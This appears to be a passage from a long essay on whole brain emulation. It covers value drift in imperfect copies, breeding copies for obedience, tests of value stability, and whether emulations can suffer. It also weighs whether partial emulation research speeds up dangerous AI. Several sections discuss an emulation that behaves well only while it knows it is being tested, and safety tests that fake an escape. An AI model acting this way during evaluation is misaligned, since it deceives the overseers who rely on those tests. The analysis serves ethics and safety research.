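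Learning from rewards could lead an emulation to value meaningless cues, and it could also make the emulation less honest. Suppose a man gains 3 units of benefit from a typical lie but feels 5 units of guilt, so he has learned to expect −2 from lying. His emulation feels only half as much guilt, so each lie is actually worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to it. At first it still expects −2 and avoids lying, as he did. But it sometimes lies under pressure, and each lie moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards 0.5. After 16 lies, the expectation is above zero, and from then on the emulation would lie whenever it got the chance.

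In this example, a frozen emulation would keep expecting −2 for as long as it ran. An emulation with faulty emotions might therefore behave better if it couldn't learn. The danger is greatest when an emulation learns well but by nonhuman rules, which could happen if its builders chose the rules by search.

Errors in the same direction add up over time, as they do across synapses. If a fault lowered an emulation's concern for others by 0.1 points a day on a 100-point scale, that concern would fall by 36.5 points in a year. Random daily errors of the same size would typically change it by only about 2 points.

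People also have influences that correct them, such as friends who object when they behave badly. If these undo 2% of the accumulated change each day, a fault that lowers the score by 0.1 points a day will lower it by at most 0.1/0.02 = 5 points in total. If isolation halves the correction to 1%, the limit rises to 10 points. The numbers are invented, but halving the correction has the same effect here as doubling the fault, so an emulation's social contact could matter as much as the size of its faults.

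### Speed, copying and self-modification

Even a faithful emulation would face conditions that no human has experienced. At five times normal speed, it would live through five years for every calendar year, and a friend who took 10 seconds to answer would seem to take 50. It might end up talking mostly to other emulations, and if those were copies of itself, they would share its blind spots. Copies would also have to compete or cooperate with each other while having the same memories and an equal claim to the same spouse and house.

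An emulation that could adjust its own settings might refuse to halve its capacity for guilt but agree to reduce it by 1% to get through a difficult week. It would then feel slightly less guilty about doing so again, and 69 such reductions would halve that capacity (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Attempts to become more intelligent might be riskier still. If a small change to one transmitter can alter what people are willing to do, nobody can safely assume that a much larger change to the brain would leave values unchanged.

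### Breeding for obedience

An operator could change an emulation's values without understanding how its brain works, by choosing which copies to keep. Suppose an operator makes 100 copies, gives them different experiences for a few weeks, keeps the most obedient one, and repeats the process with copies of it. If the copies' obedience follows a bell curve, the most obedient will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Even if copies of one person vary only a tenth as much as different people do, 12 rounds could shift obedience by 12 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 3 standard deviations of human variation. If the original emulation was average, the final copy would be more obedient than about 99.9% of people. This assumes that the operator can measure obedience accurately and that the copies vary as much in each round as in the first.

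In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, a copy that accepts deletion lets its operator replace it with a fresher one. Shulman thinks such groups could solve some coordination problems, but their unity would also make them better at overriding everyone else's values.

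In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Many copies exist only for a short task and then end or retire. Hanson expects little redesign of their minds because nobody would understand the brain well enough, so the workforce would be shaped mainly by selecting which minds to copy.

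Hanson mainly has faithful emulations in mind, and crude ones might be easier to adjust. Their builders would already have set many parameter values by search, and an operator could keep searching with a different target. The citalopram experiments suggest one crude adjustment, which is to change the strength of serotonin signalling. Strengthening it might produce a worker who was reluctant to hurt anyone but more willing to accept an unfair deal. An operator who wanted a guard or a soldier might weaken it instead.

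Operators would also have legitimate reasons to control their copies. If they started every working day from the same tested copy, its values would have no time to drift. But human employees sometimes refuse to carry out criminal orders, and an operator who chose copies that don't refuse would remove that protection. Whether the copies were used for crimes would then depend on the operator's values.

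### People who stay themselves

Most people with altered brains do not become dangerous. In the DOMINION study, about 83% of patients taking dopamine agonists had none of the four disorders. Millions of people take antidepressants for years and still love their children and meet their obligations. The patients in Koenigs and colleagues' study had lost tissue that seems important for guilt, but they still rejected every act that the healthy people almost unanimously rejected. Values may be robust because people store them in many forms, including habits, memories, beliefs and relationships, so if one fails, the others still guide behaviour.

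Antidepressants in common use mostly leave character alone, which is a good reason not to expect every small error in an emulation to produce a psychopath. But this is weaker evidence about emulations than it seems, because regulators would probably have rejected an antidepressant that made many users cruel. Nobody would have screened an emulation's errors this way before it ran. Patients also have living brains that learn in the normal human way, and most have families who notice when they change.

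Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational circuits, offers a different reason for optimism. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, while innate drives come from separate circuits in deeper structures such as the hypothalamus. These structures contain perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. If he is right, builders who wanted an emulation with human values would know to concentrate on the drive circuits, and could check them group by group.

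According to Byrnes, researchers carefully characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 of them would take about 300 years. Byrnes wants connectomes of these regions so that researchers can decide which groups to study first, and has defended such mapping against critics who think it would speed up dangerous AI. But a wiring map would not label the cells responsible for compassion, and it would show little of the chemical signalling that the hypothalamus relies on heavily.

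Checking only the drives would also not be enough. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex sends signals to deeper regions that produce the physical responses of emotion, such as a racing heart. An emulation with perfect drive circuits and a fault in this pathway might be capable of guilt but never feel it at the right time.

### Repeating moral tests

The simplest test of value stability is to measure an emulation's moral judgements and preferences at the start and again after weeks, months and years, allowing for the original person's normal variation.

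Whether a test detects a change in values depends on its questions. A test made up of the 37 scenarios on which Koenigs and colleagues' patients answered normally would have missed their impairment. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that damage to the hippocampus makes people less willing to harm one person for the greater good, the opposite of what ventromedial damage does. An emulation with both faults might therefore get a normal score, so testers should also include questions about intentions and everyday choices.

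Answers to hypothetical questions don't always predict what people do, and an emulation that had lost its guilt could still remember the right answer. Choices with real consequences are harder to fake. In Crockett and colleagues' experiments, each volunteer made 172 choices and the model predicted about 84% of them, so testers could estimate κ for a single emulation and see if it changed. They would need a reward the emulation wanted as much as the volunteers wanted money, such as extra time to run.

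### Comparing copies

Testers could start 20 copies from the same saved state, give them different experiences and measure how far their values diverge. If a few ordinary months made some copies extremely selfless and others willing to steal, the emulation would clearly be less stable than a person. But a small divergence would not prove stability, because all the copies would have the same faulty rules and might drift in the same direction.

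A better test would give half the copies a slightly different plasticity rule, within the range the evidence allows, and otherwise treat all the copies the same. If the two groups developed different values, the emulation's character would depend on something its builders had not measured. The test would not show which group was right. Running 20 copies at once would also take 200,000 to 800,000 AI chips, at 10,000 to 40,000 per emulation.

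### Long runs under stress

Some changes appear only after a long time or under pressure. In Corvol and colleagues' study, 51.5% of patients who had taken agonists had developed an impulse-control disorder by five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken them, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson’s patients taking dopamine agonists*. DOMINION found disorders in only 17.1% of patients on agonists. The two studies differed in several ways, but a single interview, like DOMINION's, will generally miss disorders that have ended or not yet begun.

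Testers could run copies for simulated years and expose them to isolation, provocation, bribes and chances to take power. Even if none of 60 copies turned against its original's values within a year, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, since the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Among 1,000 working copies, that would mean 50 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single unforeseen situation might affect them all in the same way. An emulation that realised it was being tested might behave well until the test ended. Deliberately distressing a mind that may be able to suffer would also need a strong justification.

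Testers would also have to decide which changes count as failures. People's values change with age, so an emulation whose values never changed would not be faithful. One way to judge is to restore a copy saved on the first day and show it what the later copy has done and why. If the early copy is horrified and the later copy can't give reasons the early one accepts, something has probably gone wrong. But many people at 20 would disapprove of what they believe at 50, and an emulation that had drifted badly might still be good at explaining itself.

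## Protecting emulations that might suffer

To find out whether an emulation's values are stable, testers would have to isolate it, provoke it and lie to it. This would be cruel if the emulation felt what a person would. Philosophers disagree about whether any computer program could have experiences, and an emulation's flaws make the question harder.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Functionalists believe that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers (1995) defends this view for conscious experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He argues that a system has the same experiences as a conscious brain if it has the same organisation, in enough detail to determine what it would do in any situation. He thinks copying the brain's organisation at the level of single neurons would probably be enough.

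If Chalmers is wrong and a silicon copy of a brain would feel nothing, surgeons could turn a conscious man into an unfeeling copy by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Chalmers imagines the man at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. As his neurons are replaced, his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping a single neuron with its chip and back again, which seems bizarre. If it fades, at some stage he sees only a tepid pink. But his brain works exactly as before, so he still says and believes that he sees bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that it would not fade.

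An emulation would run on ordinary processors, without a separate chip for each neuron. Chalmers extends the argument to such cases by imagining the neurons replaced with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does everything from written records of each neuron's state, much as a processor would.

Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, replies partly that consciousness may be vague. No exact number of hairs separates being bald from not being bald. Similarly, there may be a stage of the replacement at which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the man is conscious. If so, his experience need not vanish suddenly, and he need not have faint experiences while insisting that they are vivid.

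### Flawed copies

Chalmers's principle, even if correct, applies only to exact functional duplicates, which imperfect emulations are not. He discusses people with blindness denial, who can't see but believe they can, and says that "anything goes" when the mechanisms that form beliefs are impaired. His argument therefore can't show that a flawed emulation is conscious, or that its reports about its experiences are true.

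The argument does suggest the weaker conclusion that if a faithful emulation would be conscious, slightly flawed versions probably would be too. Builders could turn a faithful emulation into a flawed one by removing one synapse at a time, and it would be strange if removing a single synapse ended all experience. Experience could fade as the damage grew, because behaviour would change too, as both do when someone falls asleep. But patients can lose a lot of mental function and remain conscious. H.M. had experiences even though he soon forgot them, and people with delirium have experiences too. If any emulation can be conscious, a frozen one that holds a conversation is a strong candidate.

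### Theories that exclude digital computers

On some theories, even a perfect digital copy of a brain would feel nothing. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) cites Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. A digital computer could calculate the results of this conversion but would not carry it out.

On other theories, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the type of computer it runs on. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how the physical parts of a system constrain one another, so of two machines running the same program, one could be conscious and the other not. Electromagnetic field theories link consciousness to the field that the brain generates. Bradley and Saad (2025) note in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that both kinds of theory arguably rule out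 consciousness in ordinary computers but may allow it in unusual ones. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which shares its causal processes. Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically imitate neurons, might come closer to duplication. If one of these theories is true, builders could avoid creating suffering by using conventional chips, but the choice of chips would make no difference if functionalism is true.

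Bradley and Saad cite two surveys of experts on whether machines could be conscious. In 2020, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. Among consciousness scientists, 67% thought that machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Bradley and Saad conclude that it would be reasonable to give a working human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a person's. These probabilities are judgements, and a crude emulation might deserve lower ones.

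Treating an unfeeling program as a person could also be a serious mistake. Econlib (2016) argues that sacrificing human welfare for programs that feel nothing would be nonsense, and that preferring a world with trillions of them and no humans could be the worst moral error ever made. This is a good reason not to give emulations priority over people, but a weak one for refusing them protections that would place little burden on people.

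### Sandberg's principle

Given this uncertainty, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes assuming that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly, unless there is good evidence that it does not. Under this rule, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Sandberg told Live Science (*Uploading the Mind*) that people should give human emulations the same benefit of the doubt. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) discuss a similar precautionary principle for human brain tissue grown in laboratories.

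One objection is that the rule protects an emulated animal only as well as people protect the original. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. An emulated mouse with the legal standing of a laboratory mouse would have very little protection.

It is also unclear which models the rule covers. The Eon fly, for example, has a real fly's wiring but little of its other biology. If the rule covers every model of an animal's brain, researchers have to consider the welfare of programs that are very unlikely to feel anything. If it covers only good models, someone has to decide how good a model must be, which is as hard as the original question.

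A more serious problem with imperfect emulations is that the original can be a bad guide to what hurts the copy. A mouse with food, bedding and company is probably content, but an emulated mouse with simulated versions of all three might be in constant pain if tracing software had merged a touch fibre with a pain fibre. A virtual painkiller would help only if the builders had modelled the receptors it acts on. Sandberg's rule is therefore a sensible minimum, but anyone running a crude emulation would also have to look for distress that the original would not feel.

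The rule could be expensive to apply to human emulations. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to let a human patient die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Builders might then have to keep running many damaged emulations that they could neither cure nor learn from. Each would need thousands of high-end chips, so even a few would be a huge burden.

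### Pain without complaint, and complaint without pain

John Searle imagined a patient whose doctors are gradually replacing his brain with silicon. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that this can't happen in an exact duplicate, because every part of its brain is doing what it did before and nothing is left over to hold the new belief that he is going blind. But a flawed emulation could end up in the patient's situation if its builders reproduced the circuits for fear and pain correctly but used a separate program, trained on the person's recorded conversations, to produce its speech.

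Surgical patients occasionally wake under anaesthetic but can't move because of a muscle relaxant. A frozen emulation, which can't form lasting memories, might fail to report its suffering even if it could speak. After an hour of agony, it could truthfully say it remembered no pain, so testers would have to ask while the pain was happening.

An emulation might also complain without suffering. If the original person often mentioned headaches, a search that rewarded realistic conversation could produce a program that mentioned them too without feeling anything like pain. Even in people, a report of pain doesn't always mean distress. After certain brain injuries, some patients say that a pinprick hurts but smile and don't pull their hand away.

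Testers could check what an emulation says against activity in the circuits that are active when people are in pain. But Bradley and Saad warn that an emulation in development may spend much of its time in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscientists would not know what the activity meant. They add that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing suffering.

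### A life not worth living

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a 2013 talk in which Sandberg said that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing". An emulation left permanently terrified or confused by errors in its construction could have such an existence. The article also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares making the first conscious machines to deliberately engineering infants with mental disabilities to study them.

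Metzinger is right that nobody would approve such an experiment on children. But a disability does not by itself make a life bad, and many people with severe cognitive disabilities enjoy their lives. A frozen emulation might be cheerful. The greater worry is that an emulation could suffer distress that nobody knows how to relieve, with no way to escape or end its own life.

It is also unclear who could agree to these risks. A donor can consent to a scan, but the copy bears the consequences. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies for possible revival, some supporters of emulation think that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, who would die if the copy were terminated. On that view, a donor who agreed to a search with 10,000 candidates would be consenting for 10,000 other people. A copy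 can't consent before it exists, and once it does, it may be too confused to understand what it is being asked.

Even a clear answer might be hard to interpret. One survey respondent pointed out that if a person was enthusiastic about being emulated, a faithful emulation would by definition still say so. An imperfect emulation might say the same because its builders had discarded the versions that objected.

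### Ten minutes, ten thousand times

Suppose builders try 10,000 candidate settings for a human emulation and run each for 10 subjective minutes. If the candidates are conscious, that adds up to 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days, of experience. If the builders keep one candidate, all but 10 minutes of that experience occurs in candidates they reject. If one candidate in ten is in severe distress, the search produces about a week of severe distress. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists the possibility that training could account for much of the total suffering of digital minds, even if it is brief compared with their later use.

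No candidate suffers for more than 10 minutes, which may be less bad than one mind suffering for 69 days. But each might have the donor's memories and believe it was the donor, waking after the scan to find something terribly wrong. *Replication Ethics* (2017) discusses how much moral weight several emulations of the same brain should have. Someone who thinks exact duplicates count for less than separate people might discount the total suffering. But the candidates in a search differ by design, so they would not all be repeating one experience.

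Builders could reduce the total by rejecting bad candidates sooner. If a 10-second run eliminated 90% of them, the first round would take about 28 hours of experience and the remaining 1,000 candidates would take about seven days, or roughly eight days in all instead of 69. This would probably reduce suffering by less than it reduced running time, because the candidates that failed within seconds would mostly be silent or having seizures and might feel little, while those that lasted the full 10 minutes would be the most like people.

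A search for plasticity rules would risk much more suffering because it needs longer runs. Running 10,000 candidates for a simulated week each would produce about 192 years of experience. Builders who wanted to spare candidates suffering would therefore be tempted to stop at a frozen emulation, one without plasticity.

### At the operator's mercy

Chomanski is concerned about a danger that would remain even if the way emulations were built did not make them suffer. Under the definition he adopts, a person is vulnerable to someone who is free to withhold something that the person needs to flourish and cannot get elsewhere. An emulation depends on its operator for its body, its surroundings and every moment of its existence. Small children are nearly as dependent, but they grow up. Adults on a plane also depend on others to survive, but they chose to board, and the flight lasts only a few hours.

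Chomanski considers whether anyone may create such a being by imagining a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant an indestructible device that lets Balthasar change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone always acted justly, but wrong if people enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar and others from abusing the device.

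Chomanski doubts that regulators would do this well, partly because companies could influence whoever issued licences to create emulations. Several studies have found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little good evidence that research ethics boards protect participants. Sandberg suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, but Chomanski replies that fallible people would still have to enforce this.

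He proposes instead that protectors compete for emulations' business. Emulations would earn money and pay private agencies to protect them, switching agencies if one did a poor job. Or they could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes. Agencies would profit from finding emulations in bad conditions, because each would be a possible customer.

This might work for a faithful emulation with a valuable skill, but it would not work for many imperfect ones. A frozen emulation could not remember which agency it had hired or how its operator had treated it the day before. One with constant hallucinations might earn nothing.

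Chomanski acknowledges that competition would not protect animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. Damaged human emulations would probably need the same arrangement. Chomanski notes that people who profit from these lawsuits have a financial interest in abuse taking place. Outsiders would also rarely find any abuse without access to the operator's records.

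### When safety tests are mistreatment

Bradley and Saad argue that making an emulation safe tends to conflict with treating it well. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is so incoherent that it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she is in something like a dream or psychosis. She becomes coherent only after another million years or so of trial and error.

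The company then begins safety testing. It makes Emma believe she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes some thoughts frightening so that she stops having them, and exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this would wrong her: creation for the company's purposes, destruction of her earlier versions, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities and denial of any political voice.

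They don't predict that emulations will usually go through all this, and Emma's millions of years are far longer than the 69 days in the search example. But several of the wrongs would be hard to avoid. Testers have a strong reason to deceive an emulation that might behave well only during tests, and they can't check whether it stays kind under stress without stressing it.

Bradley and Saad consider several ways the company might avoid or make up for mistreating Emma. It could save backups of her earlier versions instead of destroying them, but it would then be creating still more of them. It could make her want to serve, but it would have to shape her by the same objectionable methods before she had that wish. It could give her great pleasure afterwards. But even if pleasure could make up for the harm done to her, making the final Emma happy would do nothing for the versions the company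 had deleted, just as a gift to one person does not make up for stealing from another.

A company might reply that unsafe emulations would be worse for everyone. Bradley and Saad accept that there is a strong moral reason to make any such system safe once it exists. But they doubt that self-defence could justify destroying the early versions, which are too incoherent to threaten anyone, and they point out that the company itself created the danger. If every company mistreated its emulations because its rivals would, the companies would together create the situation they used as an excuse.

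The conflict would probably be worse for crude emulations than for faithful ones. If builders had good reason to think a copy was faithful, they could rely partly on what they knew about the original person. The less they knew about how a copy might go wrong, the more they would need to test it, and the more likely they would be to cause suffering they couldn't recognise. Bradley and Saad suggest delaying such systems until there is a plan for both problems, or at least banning the riskiest designs and taxing any use that would be mistreatment if the system had moral interests.

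### Safeguards and their costs

Builders could emulate animals before humans. They may do so anyway, since Schons expects emulations of flies and fish larvae before those of mice and humans. They could then learn which errors cause signs of distress, and check whether a virtual painkiller changes an emulated mouse's behaviour as the real drug changes a living mouse's. But this would require experiments on living animals, and an emulated mouse can't say what it feels. Sandberg told Live Science that building a human emulation and asking it may be the only way to learn whether software can suffer.

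Short runs limit how long any candidate emulation can suffer, but builders would eventually have to run one for longer to find out whether it stayed sane.

**Removing pain pathways** could spare early candidates a great deal of suffering, but they could still feel terror or grief. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because nothing warns them to stop. Bradley and Saad add that disabling an emulation's pain system would probably impair how it functions. Settings that worked well without pain signals might also work badly once builders restored those signals, in which case they would have to search for settings again with the pain system on.

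**Stopping rules.** Builders could decide in advance which signs of distress would end a run, and let a program enforce the rule. When searching through many candidates, they could set the alarm cautiously, because they could replace any it stopped by mistake. If it wrongly stopped 5% of healthy candidates, they would lose at most 500 of 10,000. But the alarm would also affect which candidates survived. If 1,000 candidates were suffering and the alarm detected 900 of them, the remaining 100 would be those whose distress it couldn't detect. Builders who based the next round on the survivors might gradually breed emulations that suffered without setting off the alarm. A second measure of distress, never used to choose candidates, would help builders notice this.

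Builders could store emulations instead of deleting them. A stored emulation feels nothing while it is off, and someone might later be able to repair it. Storage could take little space for short runs, because candidates from one scan differ only in their settings. Builders could recreate any candidate exactly from the scan, the settings, the random numbers and a record of the inputs. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation might not be as bad as killing a person if the emulation can be copied and the person can't.

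A thief or a later owner could restart a stored emulation, possibly thousands of times. Bradley and Saad also point out that nobody has a good criterion for when to save a backup, or a plan to stop someone from eventually destroying it. For an emulation in incurable agony, permanent storage would be hard to distinguish from death, but at least it could be reversed.

**Advance directives.** Before the scan, donors could write down how long a copy may run, what should stop it, whether builders may remove its pain pathways and who should speak for it. Chomanski similarly suggests that people could hire a protection agency before their emulation exists, provided that the emulation would be the same person as the donor. A representative chosen by the donor would have fewer conflicts of interest than the operator.

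However, a donor can't foresee every way a copy might suffer, and the copy might disagree with the donor. Doctors face this problem when someone writes that they would rather die than live with dementia, then develops dementia and seems happy. If an emulation could understand the choice, its wishes should usually count for more than the donor's. If it couldn't, its representative would have to weigh the donor's directive against signs that the emulation was content or distressed.

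Directives would be hardest to apply to an emulation made from many people's data, as Emma was and as Schons expects the first emulations to be. If 1,000 donors each had an independent 1% chance of forbidding a particular experiment, the chance that none would object would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Builders would therefore probably ask donors to waive the right to forbid experiments, or recruit only people who would agree to almost anything.

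## Judging whether partial emulations make AI more dangerous

Emulation research could do harm even if nobody runs a human emulation. To copy a brain, researchers have to learn a lot about how brains work. AI developers could use that knowledge to build powerful systems with some of a brain's abilities but no human motives. People who worry about this call such systems *neuromorphic AI* because they use methods borrowed from the brain, whether or not they run on neuromorphic chips.

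### From hope to worry

At first, most people who studied the risks of advanced AI liked the idea of emulation. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's, or AGI).

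Participants in a two-day workshop in 2011 were more pessimistic. They gave humanity about a 14% chance of a good outcome if people built advanced AI from scratch before anyone emulated a brain. But they expected neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation, and thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring advanced AI sooner. They tentatively concluded that nobody should speed up emulation research.

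The economist Robin Hanson says that emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan brains finely, and good models of every type of brain cell. According to *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a 2014 online discussion, Hanson's blog post "Bad Emulation Advance" implies that people should promote cell modelling, ideally at the expense of faster computers.

The participants in that discussion were deciding whether to donate to OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans* cell by cell. One had pledged $250 because of Hanson's argument, but then worried that better cell models might also help someone build neuromorphic AI. Another replied that early work on cell models was safer, since the models would have to run on weaker computers and any change would be gradual.

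Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also treats the two technologies as linked, because people trying to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading notes on the book, adds that copying human values may require higher fidelity than making something that can do paid work, which matters for crude emulations. Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the danger when machines first overtake people. But someone might still build advanced AI afterwards, and the world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. He is more in favour of promoting emulation if people seem unlikely to learn to control AI by themselves, and less in favour if neuromorphic AI is a serious worry.

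### Scanning, computing power and understanding

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research happens. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

Suppose running one emulation takes 20,000 chips, which is within the rough 2026 estimate. Someone with a million chips could run 50 emulations, too few to transform an economy, and the number could grow only as fast as people made more chips. If scanning and cell modelling were finished only after one chip had become enough, the same person could start a million emulations on the day the software first worked, and governments would have had no experience with a smaller number.

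Eckersley and Sandberg also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would exist at the start. Their reasoning is probably that if researchers had already scanned thousands of people when they learned how to run a scan, thousands of different people could be emulated at about the same time. If scanning came last, the first person scanned might supply most of the early copies, and that person's quirks and loyalties would have enormous influence.

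Scanning first poses a serious risk of imperfect emulations, because builders with thousands of scans and little understanding would be tempted to fill the gaps by search and would have no theory to help them find their mistakes. The advice to hurry has a similar problem, since it depends on early emulations being good.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger also depends on computer security. An emulation needs processor time as a person needs food and shelter. If owners can enforce their rights to their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, an attacker could shut down other people's emulations and run copies of their own, which could upset the balance of power between countries. Slow hardware would also limit such theft. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, a thief would have to seize an entire data centre to run a handful of copies.

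Whether researchers should publish their work also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because thieves would already have the software and would need only the machines. They tentatively expect that computers can be secured, so they favour open science and free software.

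Eckersley's later remarks make that expectation look optimistic. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, he says engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but that in practice nobody does because such systems are less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypt data while sending it and decrypt it for processing. Running an emulation would mean processing its data continuously, so an ordinary cloud server would leave it exposed the whole time it ran.

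### Why almost succeeding might be worst

In 2026, one of the critics who object to filling gaps by search published the fullest case against emulation research so far. It has five steps:

1. Progress will be gradual. The parts of a brain differ in size, in speed, in rarity and in how easily instruments can reach them, so researchers will learn to emulate some parts long before others.
2. Partial emulations will therefore come before a faithful one. The critic uses the term very broadly, to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and even the tools for making such models.
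3. AI developers will take the useful parts. They are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn such parts into working systems, and will use machine learning to supply whatever is missing.
4. Faster progress in AI makes human extinction more likely, because nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe.
5. Solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem is therefore harmful, and only solving nearly all of it is good.

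The critic concludes that emulation research is harmful by default, because a project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish. The critic does not object to faithful emulations, since a decent person who could think quickly and improve their own mind carefully might be able to protect everyone else from dangerous AI.

The critic's best point is that an emulation could rescue humanity only if it had some important ability that AI lacked, and its builders would have to put most or all of that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation. Other people could then copy the ability and train it for their own purposes.

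The argument depends on how the benefit of success compares with the harm of partial progress. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of discovering something that AI developers can use, and a 5% chance of then producing a faithful emulation. If every such discovery does harm and only a faithful emulation does good, the project is worth starting only if the good is more than 12 times as large as the harm (0.60/0.05). Someone who thinks a faithful emulation would save the world might accept those odds. These probabilities are invented, and the critic's 5% and 95% are not measurements either.

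### Byrnes's defence of brain maps

Steven Byrnes, who wants connectomes of the brain's drive circuits, agrees with much of this. If someone announced an emulation project and gave no details, he would guess it was harmful, though he would want to ask questions first. He disagrees about which parts of the research are dangerous. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, had already considered whether faster brain mapping would make the arrival of AGI go better or worse, and favoured mapping.

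His main reason is that AI developers would learn little from a map that they could not learn already. Developers looking for the learning algorithm that he thinks the whole cortex shares can already read tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and study the cubic-millimetre reconstruction. A complete map would mostly add more of the same kind of tissue. It would also be a snapshot, from which developers might in principle learn what an animal knew, but little about how it worked out anything new.

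The drive circuits are different, because mapping one small group of neurons there reveals little about the next. Byrnes also thinks developers hardly need to understand these circuits to build powerful AI, because they need a good method for pursuing goals, and such a method works whether or not the goals are kind. Research on where human kindness comes from could therefore help make AI safer without making it arrive much sooner.

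Byrnes is not worried about low-fidelity emulations either. Language models already apply existing human knowledge extremely well, so an emulation that did the same would give developers nothing new. It would worry him only if it could work out things that nobody had before.

The critic answers that an emulation project would map the whole brain, including the cortex, and that human cortex might differ from mouse cortex enough to yield new ideas. The critic also doubts that anyone can learn what makes a mind's values last without studying how intelligence works. If so, the research that is safe to publish will not solve the problem.

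Behind this is a disagreement about how large a safety gain would justify speeding up AGI. The critic wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, and points out that people have often justified dangerous AI research by promising large safety gains, with bad results. In the critic's view, funders have been so poor at judging which of these trades are good that they should mostly stop looking for them. Byrnes shares the suspicion but thinks the safety gain required is "high but not infinite". He does not expect AI research to stop everywhere for good, so he thinks someone will eventually have to know how to make AI safe.

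### The most dangerous part may come last

Brain mapping has been gradual so far, moving from a worm to a fly to a speck of mouse cortex, but a working mind might still appear suddenly. Researchers would be copying a finished technology rather than inventing one. If an advanced machine were locked in a vault, people could spend years getting better at picking locks and still have no machine until the vault opened, when they would have a complete one. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can learn some principles from a brain before they can copy it. But it suggests that the tools could improve steadily for decades while the copies remained useless.

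Partial emulations already exist in the critic's broad sense, but the two main fly models can't learn. Current AI systems already perceive, speak and remember facts, so a model of how neurons respond over a few seconds would add little. Developers would probably most like to copy the brain's ability to learn from very few examples, which must depend heavily on its plasticity rules, the part researchers are least able to measure.

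If the plasticity rules come last, most of the danger would lie in the final stretch rather than being spread evenly between 5% and 95%. A project that stalled halfway might leave behind good microscopes, a wiring map and a frozen emulation, none of which would help AI developers much. The critic agrees that builders could avoid giving away the brain's learning methods by not reproducing them, but thinks the resulting frozen emulation would be of little use.

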